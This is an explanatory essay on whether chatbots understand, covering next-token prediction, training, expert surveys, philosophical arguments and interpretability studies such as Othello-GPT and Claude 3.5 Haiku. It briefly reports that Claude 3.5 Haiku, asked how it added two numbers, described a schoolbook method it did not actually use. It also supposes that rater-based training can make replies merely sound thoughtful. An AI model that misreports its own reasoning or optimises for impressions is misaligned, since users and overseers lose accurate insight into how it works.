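# Do chatbots that answer questions, write code and compose poems understand anything, and how could one test it?

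## What is being asked, and how a chatbot produces its text

A chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a user types. The chatbots that have spread since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 run on large language models, neural networks trained to continue text using vast amounts of it. These chatbots answer questions in most fields of study, write working software and compose verse on request. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether any of this involves understanding.

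An invented but ordinary exchange gives the flavour. A user asks how far a stone falls in the three seconds after someone drops it from a high bridge. The chatbot replies that it falls about 44 metres, ignoring air resistance, because gravity adds roughly 9.8 metres per second to its speed every second. The user then asks for a program that does the same calculation for any time, and the chatbot writes one in the language Python:

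```
def fall(t):
    return 0.5 * 9.8 * t ** 2
```

Last, the user asks for a couplet on the subject:

> The stone lets go, and every second's flight
> adds speed to speed until it's out of sight.

A chatbot can correctly answer a question about falling bodies, write a Python program that runs, and compose an English couplet that scans and rhymes. Some people conclude that nothing could do all this without understanding falling bodies, Python and English. Others reply that the machine has only predicted one likely word after another. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) collects statements from both camps. One AI researcher, impressed by Google's conversational system LaMDA, held that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". Critics answered that people who believe this have fallen for the Eliza effect,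 the tendency to credit a machine with understanding when its language seems even slightly human. The effect is named after Eliza, a simple 1960s chatbot whose users believed that it understood them.

### How the text is made

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with 359, 71 and 66291. A token need not mean anything by itself. Any text the model reads or writes is a sequence of tokens from the tokenizer's fixed vocabulary.

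Given such a sequence, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next:

P(token *i* | token 1, token 2, …, token *i* − 1)

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". The model computes these probabilities through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each token starts as a list of numbers, and each layer revises the list using information from other tokens, through a mechanism called attention. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the numbers for "it". The result for any input depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training.

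The model's output at this point is a list of probabilities, and a separate rule has to pick a token from it. Suppose the couplet has reached "until it's out of" and the model gives 0.6 to "sight", 0.3 to "reach" and 0.1 to "view", with practically nothing left for other tokens. The simplest rule takes the most probable token every time. But as the psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out, chatbots can also draw at random from the probabilities, often after reshaping them:

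- Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With *T* = 0.5, "sight" goes from 0.6 to about 0.78 and "view" drops to about 0.02. With *T* above 1 the odds become more even.
- Nucleus sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, as many as it takes to reach a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, "view" disappears, and "sight" and "reach" share the field two to one.

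The program then appends the chosen token to the text and feeds the whole sequence back into the model, which computes a new set of probabilities. It repeats this until the rule selects a token that marks the end of the reply. The same loop produces the 44 metres, the Python function and the couplet.

The same model, given the same request, can produce "sight" on one run and "reach" on the next, and the couplet with "reach" does not rhyme. Anyone judging a chatbot by a single reply is therefore judging only one sample of what the model can produce, so Lin asks that evaluations report the settings used to generate the reply.

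### Where the probabilities come from

The weights start out as random numbers, and an untrained model produces gibberish. The first stage of training, pretraining, runs the model over text and code from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words in total. At each position, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or laws of physics. Any information about them in the weights is there because it reduced the penalty somewhere in the text.

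Pretraining produces what Millière and Buckner call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". The model continues text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. Given the question about the stone, it might continue with four more questions from a physics worksheet, because many documents containing that question continue that way.

Post-training turns the model into a usable assistant. Engineers first train it on sample requests paired with good replies, which teaches it the form of a conversation. People then rate the model's replies by comparing or labelling them, and another round of training makes the preferred kind more probable. A patient, explanatory tone is partly the result of these ratings, so by itself it is poor evidence that the model understands what it is explaining.

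A computer can grade some tasks automatically. The model writes many attempts at a programming problem, another program runs each attempt against a set of tests, and training makes the token sequences that passed more probable. The same method works for mathematical problems with known answers. Much of the training of so-called reasoning models is done this way. As Keller and Eisenmann describe them, these models produce intermediate tokens about the problem before they give the reply. The model still produces one token at a time, but the goal of training has shifted from matching existing text to getting a result that passes.

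According to Lin, post-training adjusts the same weights as the earlier stage of training, and its changes mix with whatever knowledge and skill that stage produced. Lin therefore rejects the picture of post-training as a polite mask over the "real" model underneath.

### The bare model and the chatbot

A chatbot is a product that a company has built around the trained network. The product puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. It may also search the web and paste what it finds into the model's input, filter the output, and keep notes about the user that it inserts into later conversations. The model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, although these notes can make it look as if the model is still learning.

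Tools matter most to the question of understanding. The product can treat certain sequences of tokens as commands. In the exchange about the stone, the model might have produced a command to run the two-line program with *t* = 3. The product would have run it, added the result, 44.1, to the text, and called the model again to finish the sentence. Python would then have done the multiplication, after the model picked the right formula and requested the calculation.

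In *Machine understanding*, a review of the philosophy and psychology of the subject, Chen, Grimm and colleagues recommend that anyone who makes a claim about understanding should state which system the claim is about. They distinguish between a trained model by itself, the same model with access to tools or a person's hints, and the model and the person together as one unit. The same choice arises with people, since a graduate may understand a piece of logic only with pencil and paper. With commercial chatbots, it can be hard for outsiders to tell which system they are testing, because a single product may send different requests to different models.

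### What good performance is supposed to show

Suppose a pupil gets full marks in a physics exam on falling bodies, and her teacher concludes that she understands the topic. The teacher could mean just that she can answer the full range of such questions on the syllabus, in which case performance *constitutes* understanding. Or the teacher could mean that she has something else, such as a correct grasp of how time, speed and distance depend on one another, and that the marks are only *evidence* of it.

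The two readings are easy to confuse because they agree about most real cases. If the pupil had memorised a leaked copy of the exam paper, both teachers would withdraw the verdict. The teacher who identifies understanding with performance would say that she lacks the ability the exam was meant to sample, since she would fail the next paper. The other teacher would say that her marks no longer indicate a grasp of the subject. They would disagree only about a pupil who could answer every question anyone might ask about falling bodies, but did it all by recall. The first teacher would have to say that this pupil understands, while the second could still deny it.

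Chen and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls. The first is a look-up table, which finds the answer in a stored list of times and observed distances. The second calculates *d* = ½*gt*², the formula in the Python function above. On a certain test the table gets 83 per cent right and the formula 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance while the table records how far real objects fell. Two scientists accept these figures. One holds that the table has the deeper understanding because it does better; the other prefers the formula because it captures how distance depends on time. More testing of the same kind will not settle the matter, because they disagree about whether understanding means having the right abilities or having the right procedure inside.

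For competence in general, at least, Millière and Buckner treat a system's performance as evidence, but "at best defeasible evidence", meaning evidence that further facts can overturn. Neither success nor failure on a test is therefore conclusive. A pupil with a fever may fail an exam on a subject she understands, and a model may fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested.

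The question "Does it understand?" is also incomplete, because understanding always has a target, such as English, recursion or a patient. The exchange about the stone involves at least three targets, and success with one is little evidence of success with the others. A chatbot could write a flawless couplet on gravity and still be hopeless at physics.

Understanding comes in degrees. Chen and colleagues start from the common idea that to understand something is to see how its parts are connected, which one can do more or less well. They cite the philosopher James Woodward, who links this to the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. Someone who can only recite "44 metres" understands little about falling bodies. They understand more if they can add that the stone falls four times as far in twice the time, and more still if they can work out that the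 three-second fall would be about 7 metres on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong.

### How divided researchers are

In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). They asked whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of those who took a side, 51 per cent agreed. The figure was 67 per cent for models that also learn from images or other sensory data. Mitchell and Krakauer cited the even split as a sign of stark division among researchers. They attributed it to all 480 respondents, but it comes from the 327 who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues.

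The number is less reliable than its frequent use suggests. The organisers deliberately left "understand" undefined, so two people who answered differently may have disagreed only about what the word means. Agreement also varied by region, from 61 per cent in the United States to 31 per cent in Europe. Americans made up more than half of the sample, so a different mix of countries would have changed the total.

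Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked 303 researchers from several fields a related question, reported in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. The researchers ticked which abilities they thought the chatbots of the time lacked, and 36 per cent ticked language understanding, compared with 59 per cent for reasoning. Højer and colleagues interpret the 36 per cent as a change since 2022. They may be right, but the earlier survey asked what some model could do in principle, while theirs asked about existing systems. Respondents who left the language understanding box empty also did not necessarily believe that chatbots understand. About 71 per cent of the same respondents declined to call those systems intelligent.

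*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a smaller survey, with answers from 2025, of 76 people who work on AI and 212 members of the public. About half of all respondents strongly rejected the idea that AI systems are, or will become, capable of thought and consciousness. This question also differs from whether chatbots understand anything, since a person can deny that a chatbot is conscious and still think it understands Python.

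## The view that these abilities amount to understanding

Some people find it obvious that a system must understand something if it can explain how a stone falls, write a program to model the fall and compose a poem about it. They can mean three different things by "must", and an objection that defeats one of these claims may not affect the others.

They may be making a point about the word "understand", in the way that a bachelor must be unmarried:

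1. To understand falling bodies is to be able to do a certain range of things with the subject, such as predicting and explaining falls.
2. The model can do that range of things.
3. Therefore the model understands falling bodies.

They may mean that the performance would be impossible in practice without understanding, in the way that anyone who has swum the English Channel must be fit:

1. Nothing that lacked an understanding of falling bodies could, in practice, do that range of things.
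2. The model does it.
3. Therefore the model understands falling bodies.

Or they may be drawing an inference, like someone who sees wet streets in the morning and says that it must have rained:

1. The model does that range of things.
2. The hypothesis that it understands falling bodies explains this better than any rival hypothesis does.
3. Therefore the model probably understands falling bodies.

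The conceptual argument treats understanding as the ability itself, so it depends on that definition. The practical argument and the inference both treat understanding as something that produces the ability. The practical argument makes the very strong claim that nothing else could produce the performance. The inference claims only that understanding is the most likely explanation, and it can be wrong even when it is reasonable, just as someone who sees a wet street in the morning may sensibly conclude that it rained when a street cleaner had been out before dawn.

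### Understanding as an ability

The conceptual argument starts from an ability-based account, in which understanding something means being able to do the right range of things with it. The account's best-known precursor is Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that in most cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. He imagined a pupil learning to continue a series of numbers. The pupil may suddenly feel that he has got it, but this doesn't show that he understands, because he could have the feeling and still write down the wrong numbers. The teacher says that he understands when he can continue the series correctly.

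By that standard, a chatbot that uses "gravity" correctly in explanations, programs and verse already knows much of what there is to know about the word. But Wittgenstein described use as part of human activities, such as a builder calling for a slab and an assistant bringing one. Critics who think a chatbot's words are cut off from such activities can therefore also cite him.

James Woodward's questions about what would happen if things were different make the account more specific. For Woodward, a good causal explanation identifies the factors that would change the result if someone changed them, and how. If the stone weighed twice as much, it would still fall 44 metres in three seconds, ignoring air resistance. If someone threw it downwards at 10 metres per second, it would travel about 74 metres in that time. A person who has only memorised "44 metres" could not work out either answer.

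The philosopher Alison Hills went further and listed the abilities that belong to understanding *why* something is so. Someone who understands why the stone fell 44 metres can:

- follow another person's explanation of it;
- explain it in their own words;
- work out the 44 metres from the rate at which gravity adds speed;
- name that rate as the reason when told only about the 44 metres;
- draw the same kind of conclusion, and give the same kind of reason, in similar cases, such as a fall on the Moon.

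The list separates a person who understands an explanation from one who has memorized it, and an examiner could test a chatbot on each item. However, Hills also requires the person to believe the explanation. A critic who thinks language models have no beliefs could therefore use Hills's account to deny that a model understands, even if it does everything on the list.

A defender can drop the requirement of belief and require only the abilities, but then has to say how many abilities are enough and how reliable they must be. They would also have to accept that an impossibly large look-up table with the full range of abilities would count as understanding.

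### Whether anything could do this without understanding

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, argued that the better a neural network predicts the next word, the more it understands the text. He was speaking with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, the day after OpenAI launched its model GPT-4, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). Alan Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), contains his example of a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and announces that the name of the culprit is … To predict the next word, a reader has to have worked out who did it, and knowing how detective novels usually sound is no help.

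He made the same claim more bluntly to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published their interview as *Ilya Sutskever*. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that gave rise to the token, he said. In a talk at Stanford University in April 2023, which Stanford eCorner published as *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he said that a network cannot see the future but can narrow down the next word "from its understanding".

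The murderer's name in a famous novel appears in reviews and summaries, so a model might have memorised it. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, avoids this problem by using the transcript of an interview instead. A student asks an experienced physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before giving a new answer. The transcript leaves out her thinking, but the answer depends on it, so predicting the answer means predicting how she takes the question, what she knows and how she applies it. The page concludes that a model able to predict such an answer the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics at least as well as she can.

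Both examples describe a model that succeeds at a very hard prediction, but neither shows that training produces such a model. Solving the murder reduces the total pretraining penalty only slightly. Suppose there are six suspects. A model that has only kept track of their names can give each a probability of one sixth, for a penalty of about 1.8. A model that has solved the case and gives the culprit 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1. This reduction of 1.7 occurs once in a novel of perhaps a hundred thousand tokens. Training does push the model towards solving the case, but it pushes much harder towards many easier improvements in grammar, style and commonplace facts.

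Sutskever had some evidence that a network trained to predict text can learn more than it was trained to do. In the conversation with Huang, he recalled an early OpenAI network that was trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, yet developed a single artificial neuron whose activity corresponded to the sentiment of the review. This makes it plausible that accurate prediction leads a network to represent what lies behind a text. It doesn't rule out other ways of predicting accurately, such as the tide tables that sailors relied on for centuries before Isaac Newton explained the tides.

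The obvious reply is that tides repeat and the professor's answer does not. That is a good reason to think that a successful predictor must do something equivalent to working out the physics. Whether this amounts to understanding depends on what understanding requires. Someone who defines understanding as the ability will say that it does, but that conclusion rests on the conceptual argument. Someone who thinks understanding requires more, such as experience or contact with real falling objects, can accept everything about the professor and still say that it does not.

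Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, considers it almost self-evident that chatbots with these abilities understand language. In an interview first broadcast in October 2023, CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton*, he granted that chatbots are just trying to predict the next word, but said that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences". In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that a writer choosing the next word might also call it autocomplete, but that the choice draws on more or less everything the writer has ever learned. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) reports a Toronto lecture in which he was still arguing that language models understand language.

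Hinton put this view most briefly on the Big Technology podcast, as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*: "You can't answer a question unless you understand the question." He had in mind a system that people can ask *any* question. The statement is false if taken literally, since a pocket calculator can answer "What is 7 times 8?", but a calculator is not a counterexample to what he meant. In practice, the claim is stronger for systems that can answer a wider range of questions.

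For the CBS interview, Hinton typed a riddle of his own into GPT-4. The rooms of his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4's reply was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones. The reply also warned that painting the yellow rooms would waste resources and that the whites might not match, which Hinton said he had not thought of. This is hard to explain as a stock phrase, but it is only one example. Woodward's kind of question would have tested GPT-4 further, such as what to do if yellow took three years to fade. The yellow rooms would then need paint too, and a model that had understood the problem should change its advice.

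### Understanding as the likely explanation

To infer understanding from a chatbot's performance, one only has to show that understanding is a more likely explanation than the alternatives, not that it is the only possible one.

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) give the most ambitious argument of this kind. They start from what they call simple observations, such as that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and replies that it is Paris. They also observe that it makes suggestions, tells jokes and corrects itself when a user points out a mistake. Their second premise is that some mental features imply others. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and what it knows it also believes. Answering is an action, actions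 involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs, desires and plans.

The argument's first premise already assumes that chatbots understand, which Cappelen and Dever recognise, so they defend it separately. They argue that people are excellent at telling things that have minds from things that don't, and would be right well over 99 per cent of the time. A vast number of people have dealt with chatbots and judged that the chatbots understand and answer questions. Without contrary evidence, they conclude, we should accept that judgment.

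Some defenders of this view deny that philosophers must settle what understanding is before anyone can check whether a machine has it. They point out that biologists studied frogs long before anyone had a theory of what makes something a frog. Similarly, people can find out whether a woman speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her, even if linguists have not agreed on the rules of the language. The frog comparison helps their case less than they suppose, because biologists started with animals that people already agreed were frogs, and there is no such agreement about which machines understand.

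Cappelen and Dever describe theirs as "an argument from evidence, not an argument from metaphysics". They do not claim, as the conceptual argument does, that linguistic behaviour *constitutes* understanding. They can accept that something might behave exactly like a person and have no mind, but that bare possibility does not defeat the evidence. If Jones is found standing over a corpse with a knife, the mere possibility that he is innocent is no reason to stop suspecting him. A sceptic has to name a feature that understanding requires and show that chatbots lack it.

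Defenders of this view come closest to an inference to the best explanation when they reply to people who grant that a chatbot answers questions but deny that it knows anything. They argue that knowing some geography would explain the chatbot's correct answer about Spain and give us reason to expect more correct answers, whereas without any such knowledge the answer would look like a fluke. The argument is weak because it suggests that knowledge and luck are the only options. A process could be reliable because it is systematic, yet not be something everybody would call knowledge.

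Andy Masley, who writes about AI on his blog, makes two claims in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026), the first of two planned posts. One is that thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness. Where they do, he argues, they depend on information being available to many parts of a system at once, and current AI models can meet that condition whether or not they feel anything. The other claim is that these models seem to have the qualities that real thinking and understanding require. He argues that most leading theories of the mind strongly imply both claims, or at least make them likely enough to take seriously.

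Masley's conclusion is probabilistic, like that of the inference, but he reaches it by spreading his confidence over several theories instead of comparing explanations of what a chatbot did. His conclusion can therefore survive the failure of one theory, but it is less secure if the theories share an assumption, such as that a mind is a way of processing information, because anyone who rejects that assumption will reject them all.

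Masley rejects the complaint that this is only a quarrel about words, because people draw predictions from the words they choose. Those who say that AI cannot really think tend to conclude that it will never discover anything new, or that it will fail whenever it has to apply a line of reasoning to a new case, and these predictions can turn out wrong. He judges human terms for other machines the same way, by whether they give people an accurate idea of what the machine can do. People accept that a forklift "lifts" things, and "computer" was once a job title. A term can mislead by suggesting abilities that a machine lacks, but avoiding the term is also misleading if the machine has them.

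### The lesson of Eliza

Joseph Weizenbaum's Eliza, the program that gave the Eliza effect its name, looked for keywords in what a user typed and returned a stock phrase, often built around the user's own words. If a user typed that she was unhappy, it might reply with a question about how long she had been unhappy.

Eliza does not weaken the conceptual argument. It could not say how far a stone falls or do anything else on Hills's list, so on an ability-based account it lacks understanding, which is the right result. It somewhat weakens the practical argument by showing that a program without understanding can keep up a short, sympathetic conversation. Sutskever and Hinton can concede that such a conversation does not show understanding, since they rely on much harder tasks.

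This problem is most serious for the inference, especially the version that Cappelen and Dever defend, because they offer people's impressions as evidence. They answer that considered judgment is what counts. They argue that everyone now agrees Eliza had no mind, and that people have talked to today's chatbots for far longer and in far greater numbers than to Eliza. They also cite a transcript in which a company vice-president, unaware that he is typing to Eliza, calls the exchange ridiculous after four of Eliza's sentences and asks to talk in person. But his request shows that he still thought he was typing to a person.

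Another problem with the 99 per cent figure is that it comes from easy cases, such as people and refrigerators. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long conversation was human, so people had no practice in telling fluent speech from understanding. Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that people detect other humans rather than minds. They reply that readers readily credit fictional creatures with minds, however strange their bodies, but this doesn't address the worry that chatbots' speech misleads people. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever on several points, but accepts that people's judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions. If so, millions of users may be making the same mistake, and their number adds little support to their judgments.

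### When the measure becomes the target

The other objection is that Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, applies to how chatbots are trained. Under this law, a measure stops measuring well when it becomes a target. A school's exam results may be a fair guide to what its pupils know until the school's funding depends on the results and teachers start to drill pupils on past papers. Post-training does something similar to chatbots when it rewards the replies that people rate highly.

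A chatbot's reply may sound thoughtful only because raters preferred replies that did, which is a serious alternative to understanding as the explanation. This alternative weakens the case for understanding most when raters judge by impression, and less when the training target is close to the ability itself. For example, a model trained on programs that have to run may end up able to write programs.

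A narrower problem with the practical argument is that Sutskever's example concerns a network trained to predict text, whereas a chatbot has also been through post-training. If Anyone Builds It describes a dirty joke whose most likely last word is a swear word. ChatGPT may be able to predict that word and still supply a different punchline, because its training discouraged swearing. So a chatbot's writing is no longer a direct record of its predictions. The weights may still contain what the network learned about detectives and professors, but someone has to show that the chatbot uses it.

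Goodhart's law casts doubt on the second premise of the conceptual argument, that the model can do the full range of things, but not on the argument's definition of understanding. On an ability-based account, it does not matter whether a model acquired an ability through training aimed at a test, as long as it has the whole ability and not just the part that the test sampled. An examiner can check whether it does by asking questions that nobody used in training.

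## The view that it depends on what happens inside the model

People who find it absurd that even a complete look-up table could understand falling bodies usually adopt a model-based account. They hold that a system understands something only if it has the right internal representation of it or the right procedure for dealing with it.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic argument for looking inside a system in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued against the view that a system is intelligent, by which he meant that it has thought or reason at all, if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. This standard is demanding because the system must have good replies even to remarks that nobody happens to make, so memorising the answers to an exam would not be enough.

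Block imagined a team that writes down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always talks sense. To keep that party's replies consistent, the team might write the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. A very simple machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the judge answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints its fourth.

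This machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type. Even if the judge invented a word and asked the machine to use it, the list would include that conversation. Yet Block held that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it and wrote it down. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the kind of process that produces it.

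Block used the case of Jones to answer the objection that he had given "intelligent" a new meaning. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once and seems a genius, until it turns out that he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. People who learned of the trick would stop calling him intelligent, and they would be using the word in its ordinary sense.

The argument does not require a machine to work like a human brain. Block would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. He excluded only certain kinds of process, and admitted that he could not say much about the "richness" his machine lacked. He therefore gave a reason to reject a purely behavioural account, but no model-based account to replace it.

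A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, the example no longer shows that internal processes matter. The obvious way to look for a fault in the behaviour is to ask about today's news, since the team wrote all the replies in advance. Block had anticipated this objection, noting that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years may be perfectly intelligent and that the team could choose to imitate one.

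### How large the table would have to be

Block also considered the objection that nobody could build his machine. He roughly estimated the number of conversations at 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. That is a fair reply to a conceptual claim, but the number of conversations still matters when asking whether an actual chatbot is a look-up table.

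Suppose a chatbot has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of different texts of 100 tokens, which is about 75 English words, is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁷⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁷⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a model with a trillion weights has only 10¹² numbers in which to store everything. Nearly all of the 10⁴⁷⁰ texts are gibberish, but the table would still be too large for the model without them. Even if only three tokens could sensibly come next at each point, about 5 × 10⁴⁷ texts would remain.

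A chatbot therefore cannot work by looking up its entire input in a stored list, so whatever its weights contain must apply to many different texts.

That leaves a lot open, because a crude rule can also apply to many texts. Eliza, which Block says took two hundred lines of code, could respond to any sentence containing the word "father". Block suggested that a more practical version of his machine might combine a modest number of stored conversations with "a bag of tricks" like Eliza's. A model with a trillion weights could hold a huge number of tricks and long passages of memorised text. A model that relied on these might do well on familiar kinds of question but fail in unexpected cases.

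The count also can't rule out memorization on small tasks. There are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers below 100, and a large model could easily store them all. To find out whether it does, someone has to look inside the model.

### A game board inside a network

Interpretability researchers, who work out what a neural network computes, rely on two main tools. A probe is a small separate program trained to read some fact from the network's internal activity. In an intervention, researchers change that activity and check whether the output changes as it should if the activity represents that fact.

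The best-known early use of both was on Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a philosophical review of interpretability, discusses it at length. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc that was black three moves ago may be white now, so the list of moves doesn't directly show the current position.

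Li and colleagues trained a small language model on such lists, written as "E3, D3, C5" and so on. They never gave it the rules or a picture of the board, yet it learned to continue games with legal moves. They had also left one opening out of its training, and with it a quarter of all possible games, but the model still made legal moves after that opening.

They then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple probes did badly, while more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. This was not yet convincing, because a complex probe may compute part of the answer itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues removed much of this doubt by replacing the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. With those labels, even simple probes could identify the state of every square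 almost perfectly.

The interventions are stronger evidence. When the researchers changed the activity representing a disc so that it represented the other colour, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. The network was therefore using the representation to choose moves.

The same network also contained cruder mechanisms, such as rules for particular squares and neurons that tracked how far the game had gone. Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network relied less in the last few moves on its representation of the board, perhaps because simple rules are good enough when few squares are left. Othello-GPT had a world model and used it much of the time, but its world was a board of 64 squares with nothing hidden.

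### Addition on a clock

Nanda and colleagues also studied a task that a network could memorise completely. They trained a very small network to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 gives 13. The researchers held back many of the 12,769 possible sums for testing.

At first the network memorised the training sums, soon getting all of them right but doing badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The training included a penalty for large weights, which favours compact solutions. The researchers switched off parts of the network at different stages and found that a general procedure had formed before the jump, which came as training removed the memorised answers.

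The procedure treats numbers as positions on a circle. A clock with 12 hours shows how it works. To add 9 and 5, turn the numbers into angles: at 30° an hour, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network has no dial to turn, but it can multiply and add, and two formulas from school trigonometry do the rest:

cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° × cos 150° − sin 270° × sin 150° = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

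sin(270° + 150°) = sin 270° × cos 150° + cos 270° × sin 150° = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The angle with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 is 60°. There is no separate step for subtracting 12, because 12 is a full turn of the circle and leaves the angle unchanged.

The network then gives each possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. With 113 numbers on the circle they would score 0.998. The network gets round this by doing the same calculation on several circles that turn at different speeds, and adding up the scores. On the 12-hour clock, a second circle that turns five times as fast is enough:

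| Possible answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The other seven answers score zero or less. For sums modulo 113, the network used five speeds.

A table with 12,769 entries would give exactly the same answers as this procedure, so the two are a small, real example of Block's contrast between systems that behave alike but differ inside. While the network was still memorising, however, the difference showed in its answers to sums it had not seen. On larger tasks, where a complete table is impossible, a system that relies on memory must get some questions wrong, but it is hard to know which ones.

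### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Commercial chatbots run on far larger networks, which nobody can analyze as completely. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the small commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. When given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have used a stored direct link between Dallas, capitals and Austin.

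Single neurons in such a model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute that roughly reproduces the model's activity with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something specific, such as Texas. In the substitute they could trace which features strengthened which. Features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, and these, together with features for capitals, strengthened those for the answer "Austin". The Dallas features also strengthened the "Austin" features directly.

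The substitute is only an approximation, so the researchers checked the result on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave an answer that was not a capital. They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, noted which features stood for California, and swapped these in for the Texas features while the model processed the original sentence. The model answered "Sacramento". A stored link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain that answer, because the sentence still contained "Dallas".

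The experiment establishes that a commercial model can combine two facts without writing down the step between them, but not how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

The researchers also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92. Another uses something like a memorised table for single digits to find that the last digit is 5. Combining the two gives 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A chatbot's account of its method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

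### Impossible streets and lawless planets

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that networks can predict very well without a coherent model of their domain. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York, then asked for routes between pairs of places that had not occurred together in training. The networks were good at producing legal turns, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the routes, it contained streets that could not exist.

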